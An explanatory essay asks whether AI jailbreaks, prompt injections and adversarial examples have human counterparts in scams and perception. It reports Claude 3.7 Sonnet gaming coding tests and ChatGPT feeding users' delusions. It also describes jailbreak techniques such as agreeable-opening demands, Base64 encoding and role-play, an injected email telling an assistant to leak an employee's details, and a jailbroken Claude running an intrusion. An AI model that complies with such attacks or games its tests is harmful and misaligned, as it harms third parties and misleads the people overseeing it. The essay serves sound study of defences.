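# Whether AI jailbreaks and adversarial inputs have human counterparts

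## Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and the ways people are tricked

An AI system that behaves well in ordinary use can misbehave when someone gives it an odd string of characters, a slightly reworded request, a role-play scenario or an altered image. Some writers conclude that these systems work so differently from human minds that nobody should trust them as they would trust a person. Others reply that con artists, fake emails and orders falsely said to come from a boss do much the same to people. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as "the same".

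Two recent crimes show why it is tempting to compare jailbreaks with the ways people are tricked. In December 2025 an unknown hacker began using Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, against Mexican government networks. Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) relays the account of Gambit Security, an Israeli startup that found the conversations. The hacker first told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that legitimate testers have no need to hide what they do. The hacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, and Claude went on to run thousands of commands. Gambit reports that the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute say they found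 no breach. Anthropic did confirm the jailbreak, saying that the hacker kept probing until Claude's safeguards failed.

In the human case, from early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design firm, received an email asking for a secret transaction and suspected fraud. According to the police account in a report by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, the worker dropped these doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, including one of the chief financial officer. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the worker sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers and discovered the deception only after checking with head office. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott,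 2026) describes a later US case in which the accused allegedly posed as executives and lawyers.

Claude and the finance worker both noticed the right warning sign and went ahead anyway, but for different reasons. The worker received new evidence, false but convincing, that the request came from colleagues. As far as Gambit's account shows, the playbook gave Claude more detailed instructions but no better proof of permission.

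### Attacks on AI systems

A language model such as Claude produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by predicting what should come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The attacker is therefore the user, and any victim is someone else.

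Unlike a jailbreak, prompt injection works against the user. Instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, lead it to act against its user's wishes. This is possible because trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model in one stream. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the term more broadly. Its glossary (NIST, 2025) also includes a "direct" form, which the user types in, and calls the hidden form "indirect". The hidden form is the one that resembles fraud, because an outsider deceives an agent at the expense of the person the agent works for.

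An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system err, often an ordinary image with a small calculated change. That change is the perturbation. For an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, the attacker's problem has a standard form:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \bigl[\, 1 - p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) \,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and $y$ is its correct label, say "cat". The perturbation $\delta$ is a second list of numbers to add to the first. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers set by training, and $p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)$ is the probability the classifier gives to "cat" after the perturbation. The expression in square brackets is the total probability it gives to the wrong labels. The size of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|$, is often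 the largest change to any single number in the list, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size. The instruction "arg max" selects the perturbation within the limit that makes the wrong labels as probable as possible, and $\delta^{*}$ is the result. Researchers more often write the formula with a "loss", usually the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which gives the same perturbation.

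Finding an adversarial perturbation is easiest with white-box access, the ability to read a system's internal parameters and calculate an attack from them. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the probability of "cat", changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. A colour image 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large shift in the output. An attacker without this access can build the perturbation against a different system and hope it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Defenders can run the same search and train the classifier to label the results correctly. This produces a robust network, one that small perturbations fool less often.

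The formula also depends on human judgement. The label $y$ is correct because people would call the picture a cat, and the limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the change small enough that they still would. An adversarial example in this strict sense is therefore an image that people are supposed to classify correctly. Whether such small changes affect people is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

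The idea of an adversarial example needs some adjustment for text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Attackers on language models replace or add whole tokens, so the limit on changes becomes a cap on the number of tokens or a requirement that the meaning stay the same. The goal also changes, from a wrong label to a reply that complies with the attacker's request. NIST's definition of an adversarial example is broad enough to cover all this, since it requires only a modified input that induces "misclassification or misbehavior".

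### Tricks on people

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into giving up access, money or information. NIST's *social engineering* collects official definitions of varying breadth. Some cover only tricking a person into revealing information such as a password, while others add unauthorised access and fraud. The Arup case fits only the broader definitions, because the worker gave away money and the company says the fraudsters compromised none of its internal systems.

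Phishing is the most familiar variety. NIST's *phishing* describes it mainly as the use of fake messages or websites that appear to come from a legitimate business or a reputable person and ask for sensitive data. Pretexting is inventing an identity or situation to make a request seem proper. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* gives the examples of posing as a support technician or an auditor. The bug-bounty story, though told to a machine, was also a pretext by that standard.

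A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency of human judgement to depart from a norm of accuracy or consistency. In anchoring, for example, people who see an arbitrary high number before estimating a quantity tend to give higher estimates than people who see a low one. Social engineering is something an attacker does, and it can succeed without exploiting any bias. The finance worker relied on the rule that someone with a colleague's face and voice is that colleague. That rule had worked very well for most of history and failed because the technology of imitation had improved, which is a different kind of failure from anchoring.

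### Two proposed causes of jailbreaks

Much of the later literature on why jailbreaks work starts from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction, such as to open the reply with an agreeable phrase. Once the reply has begun that way, its most natural continuation is to comply.

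The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. The usual example is Base64, a scheme for writing data as strings of letters and digits. A model that learned Base64 in pretraining can answer a harmful request written in it, although it would refuse the same request in plain English.

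To test these ideas, the three researchers tried 30 attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. When they made harmful requests plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% and Claude with none. Demanding an agreeable opening raised GPT-4's figure to 22%, while demanding a neutral greeting raised it only to 6%, which suggests that the agreeable words, not just the presence of an extra instruction, caused most of the increase. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to the main Base64 attack, which succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the weaker model could not read the code. The most effective combination of methods succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4, and for every request in the main test set at least one attack worked on each model.

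Wei and colleagues argued from this that larger models and more data would not remove either cause. Competing objectives are built into the training. The procedure behind GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for drifting far from its earlier predictions, so safety always competed with other objectives. Mismatched generalisation would persist because safety training has to cover each new ability a model gains. But they could study the commercial models only from outside, and they described their support for the two causes as indirect. The models are also long obsolete, so the percentages are no guide to current systems.

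Later researchers have kept the distinction but found it incomplete. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the two causes. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a narrow part of a larger scheme with seven families of technique, including impersonation, persuasion, obfuscation and goal conflict. The larger scheme is more useful for a comparison with people because it separates methods that con artists also use, such as invoking authority or urgency, from methods such as encoding that have no obvious counterpart in a con.

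Other work has looked inside the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of a reply. This helps explain why getting a model to begin its reply agreeably is so effective, since it is then past the only stretch where refusal was likely. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow in this sense. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) gives more direct support to the idea of competition. It reports experiments that switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when some heads were switched off and less often when others were, as one would expect if separate parts of the model promote refusing and carrying on.

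Recognising harm and refusing are also separable. *HARC* (2026) tracks an internal signal for each while a model reads a prompt. A well-known role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, while an attack that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both. These results fit the two causes proposed in 2023 quite well. In the role-play case the model registers the harm but something overrides refusal, and in the code case it hardly registers the harm at first. A third attack, which uses another model to reword the request, fits less neatly because it lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides causal evidence on role-play. The models studied still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction weakened at the point where the answer began, and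 reversing selected internal changes there restored refusal.

### Four senses of "counterpart"

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a type of social engineering and compares it to phishing. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the comparison misleading. Both could be right, because a human weakness can be the counterpart of an AI weakness in at least four senses.

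In the strictest sense, a jailbreak or adversarial input has a human counterpart when the same image or text misleads both a person and a machine. Experiments that show identical altered images to people and classifiers test for this directly. In a looser sense, the inputs can differ but must work on the same principle, such as deference to authority or a commitment already made. Experiments that try classic persuasion techniques on language models fall under this looser sense.

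A shared cause is harder to establish, since two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that people and models might share a cause because models learn from vast amounts of human conversation and absorb its patterns of social influence. If so, a model that yields to flattery has learned to do so from people. Proving this would take evidence of how the response arises in both people and models, not just evidence that they behave alike.

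The last sense of "counterpart" is a similar compliance rate under comparable attack. The compliance rate is the share of trials in which a person or model does what is asked, and the comparison depends heavily on which attacks count as comparable. Many of the single attacks in *Jailbroken* worked on fewer than a quarter of requests to GPT-4, but an attacker who could try 28 of them in turn succeeded on every request. The model kept no memory of earlier attempts, so the attacker could start afresh each time. Few employees face 28 attempts from a fraudster under those conditions.

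An input that subverts an AI system but would have no comparable effect on a person may still use a technique that works on people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a company restructuring, but partway through it tells any AI assistant handling the inbox that it has full authority to send an employee's details to a certain address. The email worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Phishing commonly relies on the same friendly tone and claim of official approval, so the technique has a clear human counterpart. The email itself probably has none, because its crucial lines are addressed to software. They give a human reader no instructions, and that reader might well wonder why a colleague was writing to the assistant.

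## The case that AI systems are subverted by triggers alien to people

The email addressed to an AI assistant is a mild example of an alien trigger, an input that subverts AI systems but not people. Writers who take such inputs seriously have concluded that AI systems have strange drives that merely overlap with helpfulness and, more modestly, that good behaviour is a weaker sign of trustworthiness in an AI system than in a person. Either conclusion could be true without the other. A system with helpful aims could still misread requests in ways nobody expects, and a system with strange aims could, like a con artist, understand people perfectly well.

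### From jailbreaks to strange drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for the conclusion about motives in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that current AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. But a system that wants to be helpful would behave this way, and so would one with a mixture of odd drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour under typical conditions and would produce something else if conditions changed. The two would look the same in ordinary use, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at edge cases.

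Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's edge cases involve no attacker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, cheated on coding tests, apologised when a user caught it, and cheated again. They cite jailbreaks as evidence that even where strangeness does not appear by itself, it is "not at all far beneath the surface". Skilled jailbreakers often find a working jailbreak within hours of a model's release, and they say that no amount of training or testing has stopped this. They infer that training produces a pleasant surface without settling what lies under it.

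They compare this with evolution. Natural selection "trained" early humans to pass on their genes, and for a long time they did. Then people invented birth control, and birth rates collapsed. Human drives had matched the goal of reproduction only under ancestral conditions. By the same reasoning, an AI's drives may match helpfulness only under conditions like those of its training. In this comparison, people's drives also diverged from the goal that shaped them, so the supposed difference between people and AIs must be that an AI's drives are much further from ours.

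Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing what is good is not enough to make a model do it, so misbehavior need not come from a failure to understand. They cite cases in which ChatGPT fed users' delusions over long conversations, although it will readily explain, if asked, that doing so is harmful. They admit that the knowledge might just be hard for the model to use six hours into a conversation, and that anyone's account of the underlying drives is speculation.

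Events since 2025 support their claim that jailbreaks are easy to find. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Schneier reports another case in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. These results are evidence that safety training is shallow, as the research on the first few tokens of a reply also suggests, but they don't show that the models have alien drives. Shallow training would fail just as often if the underlying system simply followed almost any instruction.

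In the jailbreak that Yudkowsky and Soares chose as their example, a DeepSeek model responded to an odd-looking prompt with a recipe for an illegal drug. This broke its developer's rules, but giving the recipe to a user who wants it is ordinary obedience, which competing objectives explain without any alien drive. Yudkowsky and Soares call the example tame and say that other jailbreaks get weirder, but their stronger evidence about motives comes from cases like the delusions, where the model did something its developers never intended and nobody had tricked it.

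It is also unclear whether a jailbreak exposes what lies beneath a model's friendly persona. The RLHF Book, an online guide to how developers train chatbots, recounts a debate about the "shoggoth", a popular image of a language model as a monster wearing a friendly mask. In that debate, the essayist Gwern observed that jailbreaks often work by swapping one persona for another, though something beneath the personas must be doing the acting. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a model doesn't become kind by playing a friendly assistant, any more than it becomes a sea captain by playing one. This is a good reason to doubt that either persona, friendly or jailbroken, is the real one.

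### Alien concepts and the value of good behaviour

The argument about evidence applies whatever an AI's goals are. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Evitable, objects to arguing from behaviour alone that AIs are more trustworthy than humans. Nobody can test a person or an AI in every situation, so we watch a few and guess at the rest. With people the guesses are fairly good, because we share an evolutionary history and most of us show signs of nerves when we lie. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably handle legal problems that were not on it. An AI that passes may have used different means. Its developers have also trained it to win human approval, so a trustworthy manner is weaker evidence that it is trustworthy.

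In this argument, adversarial inputs are evidence of "alien concepts". Even when the AI otherwise seems to have grasped a concept, it responds to features of the data that people can't see or make sense of, and people can't foresee where it will go wrong.

An artificial example shows how a system can pass every ordinary test with the wrong concept. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. A rule of the kind it learned calls a point "inner" when

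$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i^2 < 1$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the coordinates of the point and $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ are weights set by training. The rule is correct everywhere only if every weight lies between about 0.59 ($1/1.3^2$) and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million random ones, yet most of its weights were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the errors from weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An adversary can avoid this cancellation by picking a point that lies along a single badly weighted coordinate.

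A program that recognises birds could be using a category that matches birds in ordinary photographs but not in other images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues drew that lesson from adversarial examples in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) recounts that they compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it.

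Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a classifier misidentified them, then labelled each picture with the classifier's mistaken answer. A picture that a person would recognise as a bicycle might be labelled "bird". A new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish birds from bicycles but that people don't notice. This is probably the best evidence for alien concepts, because it shows a machine using a category that works but that people don't have.

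The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that such classifiers reason in an alien way but deny that their odd mistakes show a lack of intelligence. They point out that optical illusions would make people look ridiculous to a creature immune to them. But their position does not rebut the argument about evidence, because they also warn against inferring broad ability from a good result on one kind of test.

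Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned that warning into a formal condition. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones. A set of exam questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

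$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

No person who misunderstands the concept could answer all the exam questions correctly, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it can pass the exam without understanding the concept.

To test this, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but even after a correct definition they failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an alternating rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. The argument works only if people who can define a concept can also use it. That is plausible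 for a haiku but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which plenty of people can define but fail to spot. The models tested are also old. Current ones do far better on easy tasks but still fail some of them unexpectedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected elementary questions that at least one recent model had got wrong. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repetition and on close variants of the question.

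Unexpected failures matter most when people act on their guesses about a model. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) gathered 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not match those generalisations. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them, because people trusted them with tasks they would fail.

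The claim that people can't foresee a machine's mistakes is too strong for at least some images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often pick out the label a machine had given to a seemingly meaningless pattern. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with the machine was weak and varied greatly from person to person. Choosing a machine's answer from a list is also much easier than predicting which inputs will cause mistakes, which is what a user needs to do when deciding whether to trust an AI.

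### Different concepts or different senses

A commenter raised a different objection with Krueger, suggesting that these failures might come from how machines take in sensory data and have little to do with their concepts. That would be more encouraging, because engineers might be able to fix a sensory problem, while a deep mismatch of concepts could be intractable. Krueger called this a good point and did not know of research that had addressed the question in quite that form.

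Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should separate what a system knows from what it does on a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know something about gravity but lack motor control. Adversarial images put people at a disadvantage. A classifier receives the exact numbers in the file, while a person looks at a screen through eyes that see sharply only at the centre. Some perturbations are too small to change what an ordinary display shows, so a person's failure to react to them is not evidence about the human mind. When researchers required an attack to work through a simulated retina, an altered image of a cat began to look like a dog to people as well, at least in a brief glimpse.

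Some differences remain under fairer conditions. Firestone describes nine image networks that performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Poor perception can't explain that, and a missing concept seems much more likely. But those networks are several generations old. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that newer vision models matched or exceeded human accuracy and came closer to human patterns of response. In the *Humanity’s First Exam* results, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This fits the sensory explanation, although the questions were not attacks and the percentage depends partly on how many of them contained pictures.

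*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies Firestone's distinction to language models and notes that their performance can depend on the format of a prompt and on how software divides the text into tokens. A model might therefore fail on an odd spelling because of how it takes in text, a problem closer to bad eyesight than to a strange idea of harm. The same work warns of two opposite errors: reading human tendencies into a model too easily, and dismissing an ability because the model achieves it in an unfamiliar way.

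If the sensory explanation is right, it weakens the argument about motives much more than the argument about evidence. A fault in how a system receives its input doesn't indicate what goals the system has. But someone who can't predict the fault has the same reason to be careful, whichever part of the system produced it.

### What the view predicts

If this view is right, image perturbations that change a classifier's answer should not affect human judgement, even when people can see the altered picture properly. Its defenders also expect the problem to last. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that more computing power would not remove the strange exceptions from what networks learn, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that training on adversarial examples would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. An experiment by Aleksander Madry and colleagues gives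 Christiano some support, although it used handwritten digits, which are among the simplest images to classify. An attacker could fool their robust network only by making changes that a person would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 so that it resembled a 4.

The strongest evidence for this view should come from text. Meaningless strings and rewordings that preserve meaning should subvert models but have no effect on people. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of glitch tokens, rare strings that make some models behave erratically.

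The view's prediction about persuasion is less clear. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the chatbot Grok as a "bizarre and sycophantic alien entity" and quote Elon Musk's admission that it was too eager to please. People often have that weakness too. Since models learn from human writing, flattery and appeals to authority could work on them even if the view is right. The view predicts something about persuasion only if it includes the claim that these tactics work differently on models in detail. For example, a model might yield to a claim of authority that no sensible person would believe, or its response might change with wording that people would ignore.

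On this view, role-play should loosen a model's rules more than a person's, because the well-behaved assistant was already a role. A person who plays a poisoner on stage still doesn't poison anyone. The role-play result in *HARC* is what one would expect if the model detected that it should refuse but complied anyway, but one would expect the same of an employee who obeys an order while knowing it is wrong. Better evidence for the alien view would be a model that abandons its rules for a story too flimsy to fool anyone.

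## The case that people have the same kind of weakness

The claim is that minds shaped by learning or evolution behave sensibly on the kinds of input that shaped them but can go badly wrong on others. This doesn't require that the strings and pictures that work on machines also work on people. People may seem sturdier than machines because nobody has searched as hard for the inputs that would subvert them.

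### Adversarial examples for human values

In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why human values should be free of the faults of machine-learning systems, which go wrong on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data. Evolution and learning also shaped human values with little foresight, so Dai saw no reason to expect those values to give sensible answers in every situation. Dai had previously thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested to Dai that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly outside it.

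Dai worried mainly about what AI could do to people. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what its users most wanted might in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. It could end up offering them something far more addictive than today's video games, or an extremely persuasive but wrong moral argument. Deliberate manipulators would also have an advantage over defenders, because they can easily check whether the target has adopted the values they wanted, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a narrower attack on human judgement, in which someone tampers with the explanation that accompanies an AI system's wrong answer so that the user, such as a doctor seeking advice, accepts the answer.

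In the discussion that followed, an AI safety researcher expected quick intuitions to be badly wrong outside familiar environments but doubted that this was true of explicit reasoning. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe, or people can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases where people had already got past this safeguard in others, and doubted that it would hold against a more powerful search.

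The researcher also argued that adversarial examples make a classifier fail very close to its training data, on an ordinary photograph with a slight change, whereas human reasoning has worked in environments far from the ones in which people evolved. I think this point is harder to answer. Dai's examples of sudden power and new technologies involve very unfamiliar situations, so they don't show that people fail in situations close to familiar ones. A persuasive but wrong argument is a better match, since it may differ from a sound one by a single faulty step.

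Values also have no agreed correct answers, unlike images, which people can label. Another commenter asked how a value system could be wrong by its own standard. Dai replied that some values seem less arbitrary than others and that philosophical reasoning might help to sort them. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities exploit the part of the mind that judges how much good we are doing, but that example avoids the problem because how much a charity helps is a matter of fact. For values themselves, one workable standard is whether people would reject a judgement after enough time and friendly discussion, as some former cult members do, though people can apply it only after the damage is done.

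### What an attacker can know about a brain

Nobody has white-box access to a person, meaning that nobody can read a brain's parameters and use them to calculate an attack. People may therefore seem robust only because the attacks they have faced have been weak.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, made this idea precise for neurons in the visual system. They defined the sensitivity of recording site $i$ to small changes in an image $x$ as

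$$s_i(x, \varepsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} \; \bigl|\, r_i(x) - r_i(x + \delta) \,\bigr|$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the response to the image and $\delta$ is a perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$. Sensitivity is the largest change in response that any such perturbation could cause. An experimenter who doesn't know the worst perturbation can report only the largest effect found so far, which is a lower bound. Random trials give a very low one. If the response is roughly linear over small changes, a random perturbation typically has about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the effect of the best one of the same size, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. For an image of about 150,000 values, that is roughly 1/390.

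To get a better bound, the researchers built a substitute for white-box access. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. They fitted an artificial network to the responses, calculated perturbations against it, showed the altered images to the monkey and used the new responses to improve the fit. At the smallest perturbation size, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. By the end, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary image classifier but slightly more sensitive than those of a robust network. Yet human volunteers who compared the original images with the least altered ones spotted the difference 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

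The growth from day to day is good evidence that measured robustness depends on how well the attacker knows the target. The experiment measured the monkey's neural activity and not its choices, so it doesn't show that the monkey misidentified anything. Guo and colleagues accept that a later stage of the brain may correct the errors.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures of animals and asked people to name the animal in each one. They calculated the perturbations on robust networks, which resemble human vision more closely than ordinary ones do. With a perturbation of size 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network had very little effect. The researchers regard their estimates as lower bounds, because even their best network only approximates human vision.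 But Guo and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker with a limit above 20 on the same scale could fool people by pasting another object into the picture. If the altered picture looks like a dog, someone who answers "dog" has arguably made no mistake.

Data about a person's habits might be another substitute for reading their brain. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein fears a feed that generates video, audio and text to suit one person's online history. The talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) presents adversarial images as a warning that such precise control of a brain may be possible. The evidence in the talk is much more modest, since a small perturbation shifted people's choices by only 2% to 3%.

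The argument from access has testable consequences, so its defenders can't explain away every failure to fool people by saying that the attacker needed to know more. Attacks on people should get stronger as models of the brain improve. If researchers could predict the brain's responses closely and still couldn't change people's judgements, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Such tests are becoming possible. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes fitting a network to human brain scans, calculating images meant to activate chosen regions, and showing them to people in a scanner.

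If a single attempt made without special access often subverts a model but rarely subverts a person, access can't explain the difference. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) comes close to showing that such attempts often work on models. The researchers placed text that imitated a model's private reasoning in a user's message. They didn't use the models' parameters and allowed only one attempt per request, yet the attack worked about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of the same requests made plainly. The researchers did need samples of each model's reasoning, and nobody has comparable samples of a stranger's thoughts. Even so, the argument from access explains adversarial images much better than it explains jailbreaks, many of which people write without any inside knowledge.

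### Prompt injection as a confidence trick

Defenders of this view can also point to the attacks that work in practice. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attackers could add an instruction to a Wikipedia page, and models that had not been trained on this trick would often obey. As models became less vulnerable to bare commands, attackers added context and claims of permission. OpenAI's example is the restructuring email that worked in half of the tests. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data* describes how researchers carried out what appears to be the same attack. They persuaded the agent that it had authorisation, made the destination address look harmless and added a sense of urgency, all of which are common in phishing.

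Jailbreaks provide some similar evidence. In *PrompTrend* (2025), emotional role-play, persona appeals and similar techniques succeeded in 4.9% of trials, compared with 2.7% for requests disguised in code. The paper's conclusion that models inherit a human-like susceptibility goes beyond these results, because both rates are low and provide little evidence about causes.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with outsiders, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. A sensible employer expects some of these lies and threats to work, so it caps the refunds a worker can give and uses software to flag likely phishing. Filters alone aren't enough, because spotting a well-made prompt injection is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

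OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. To do harm, an attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the agent) and a "sink" (an action that is dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a stranger). Since an agent that reads email and web pages can't avoid every hostile source, OpenAI also guards the sinks. A system called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Apps the agent builds run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment monitored for unexpected communications.

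These are good precautions, but they would make sense for any unreliable agent, whatever the cause. A shop might cap refunds to guard against faulty software as well as gullible staff. The change in attackers' methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. If developers train models to ignore crude commands, the attacks that still work will tend to resemble legitimate requests, even if models and people fall for them for different reasons.

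OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human worker, although it says using such a model won't always be feasible or cost-effective. That expectation is plausible if models fall for prompt injections because they are gullible. It is less clear that intelligence would help if the fault lies in how a model works out who is speaking.

### Whether the comparison with scams misleads

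In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", would probably never be fully solved (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. It says scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to spot scams but only OpenAI can fix its models.

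OpenAI built an automated attacker for security tests, and it exploited this flaw to hijack the agent through hidden instructions in an email to the user. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter. A human assistant might fall for a convincing message that appeared to come from the user, but would hardly mistake a passage in someone else's email for the user's own request.

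Ye and colleagues have since given a detailed account of how such mistakes happen. A model receives a single stream of text, in which software labels each stretch as coming from the user, a web page or the model's own reasoning. To test whether models track these labels, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the probe could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers then labelled an entire conversation as the user's words, the probe still classified passages written in the style of the model's reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected text registered least strongly as the user's and 70% when it registered most strongly.

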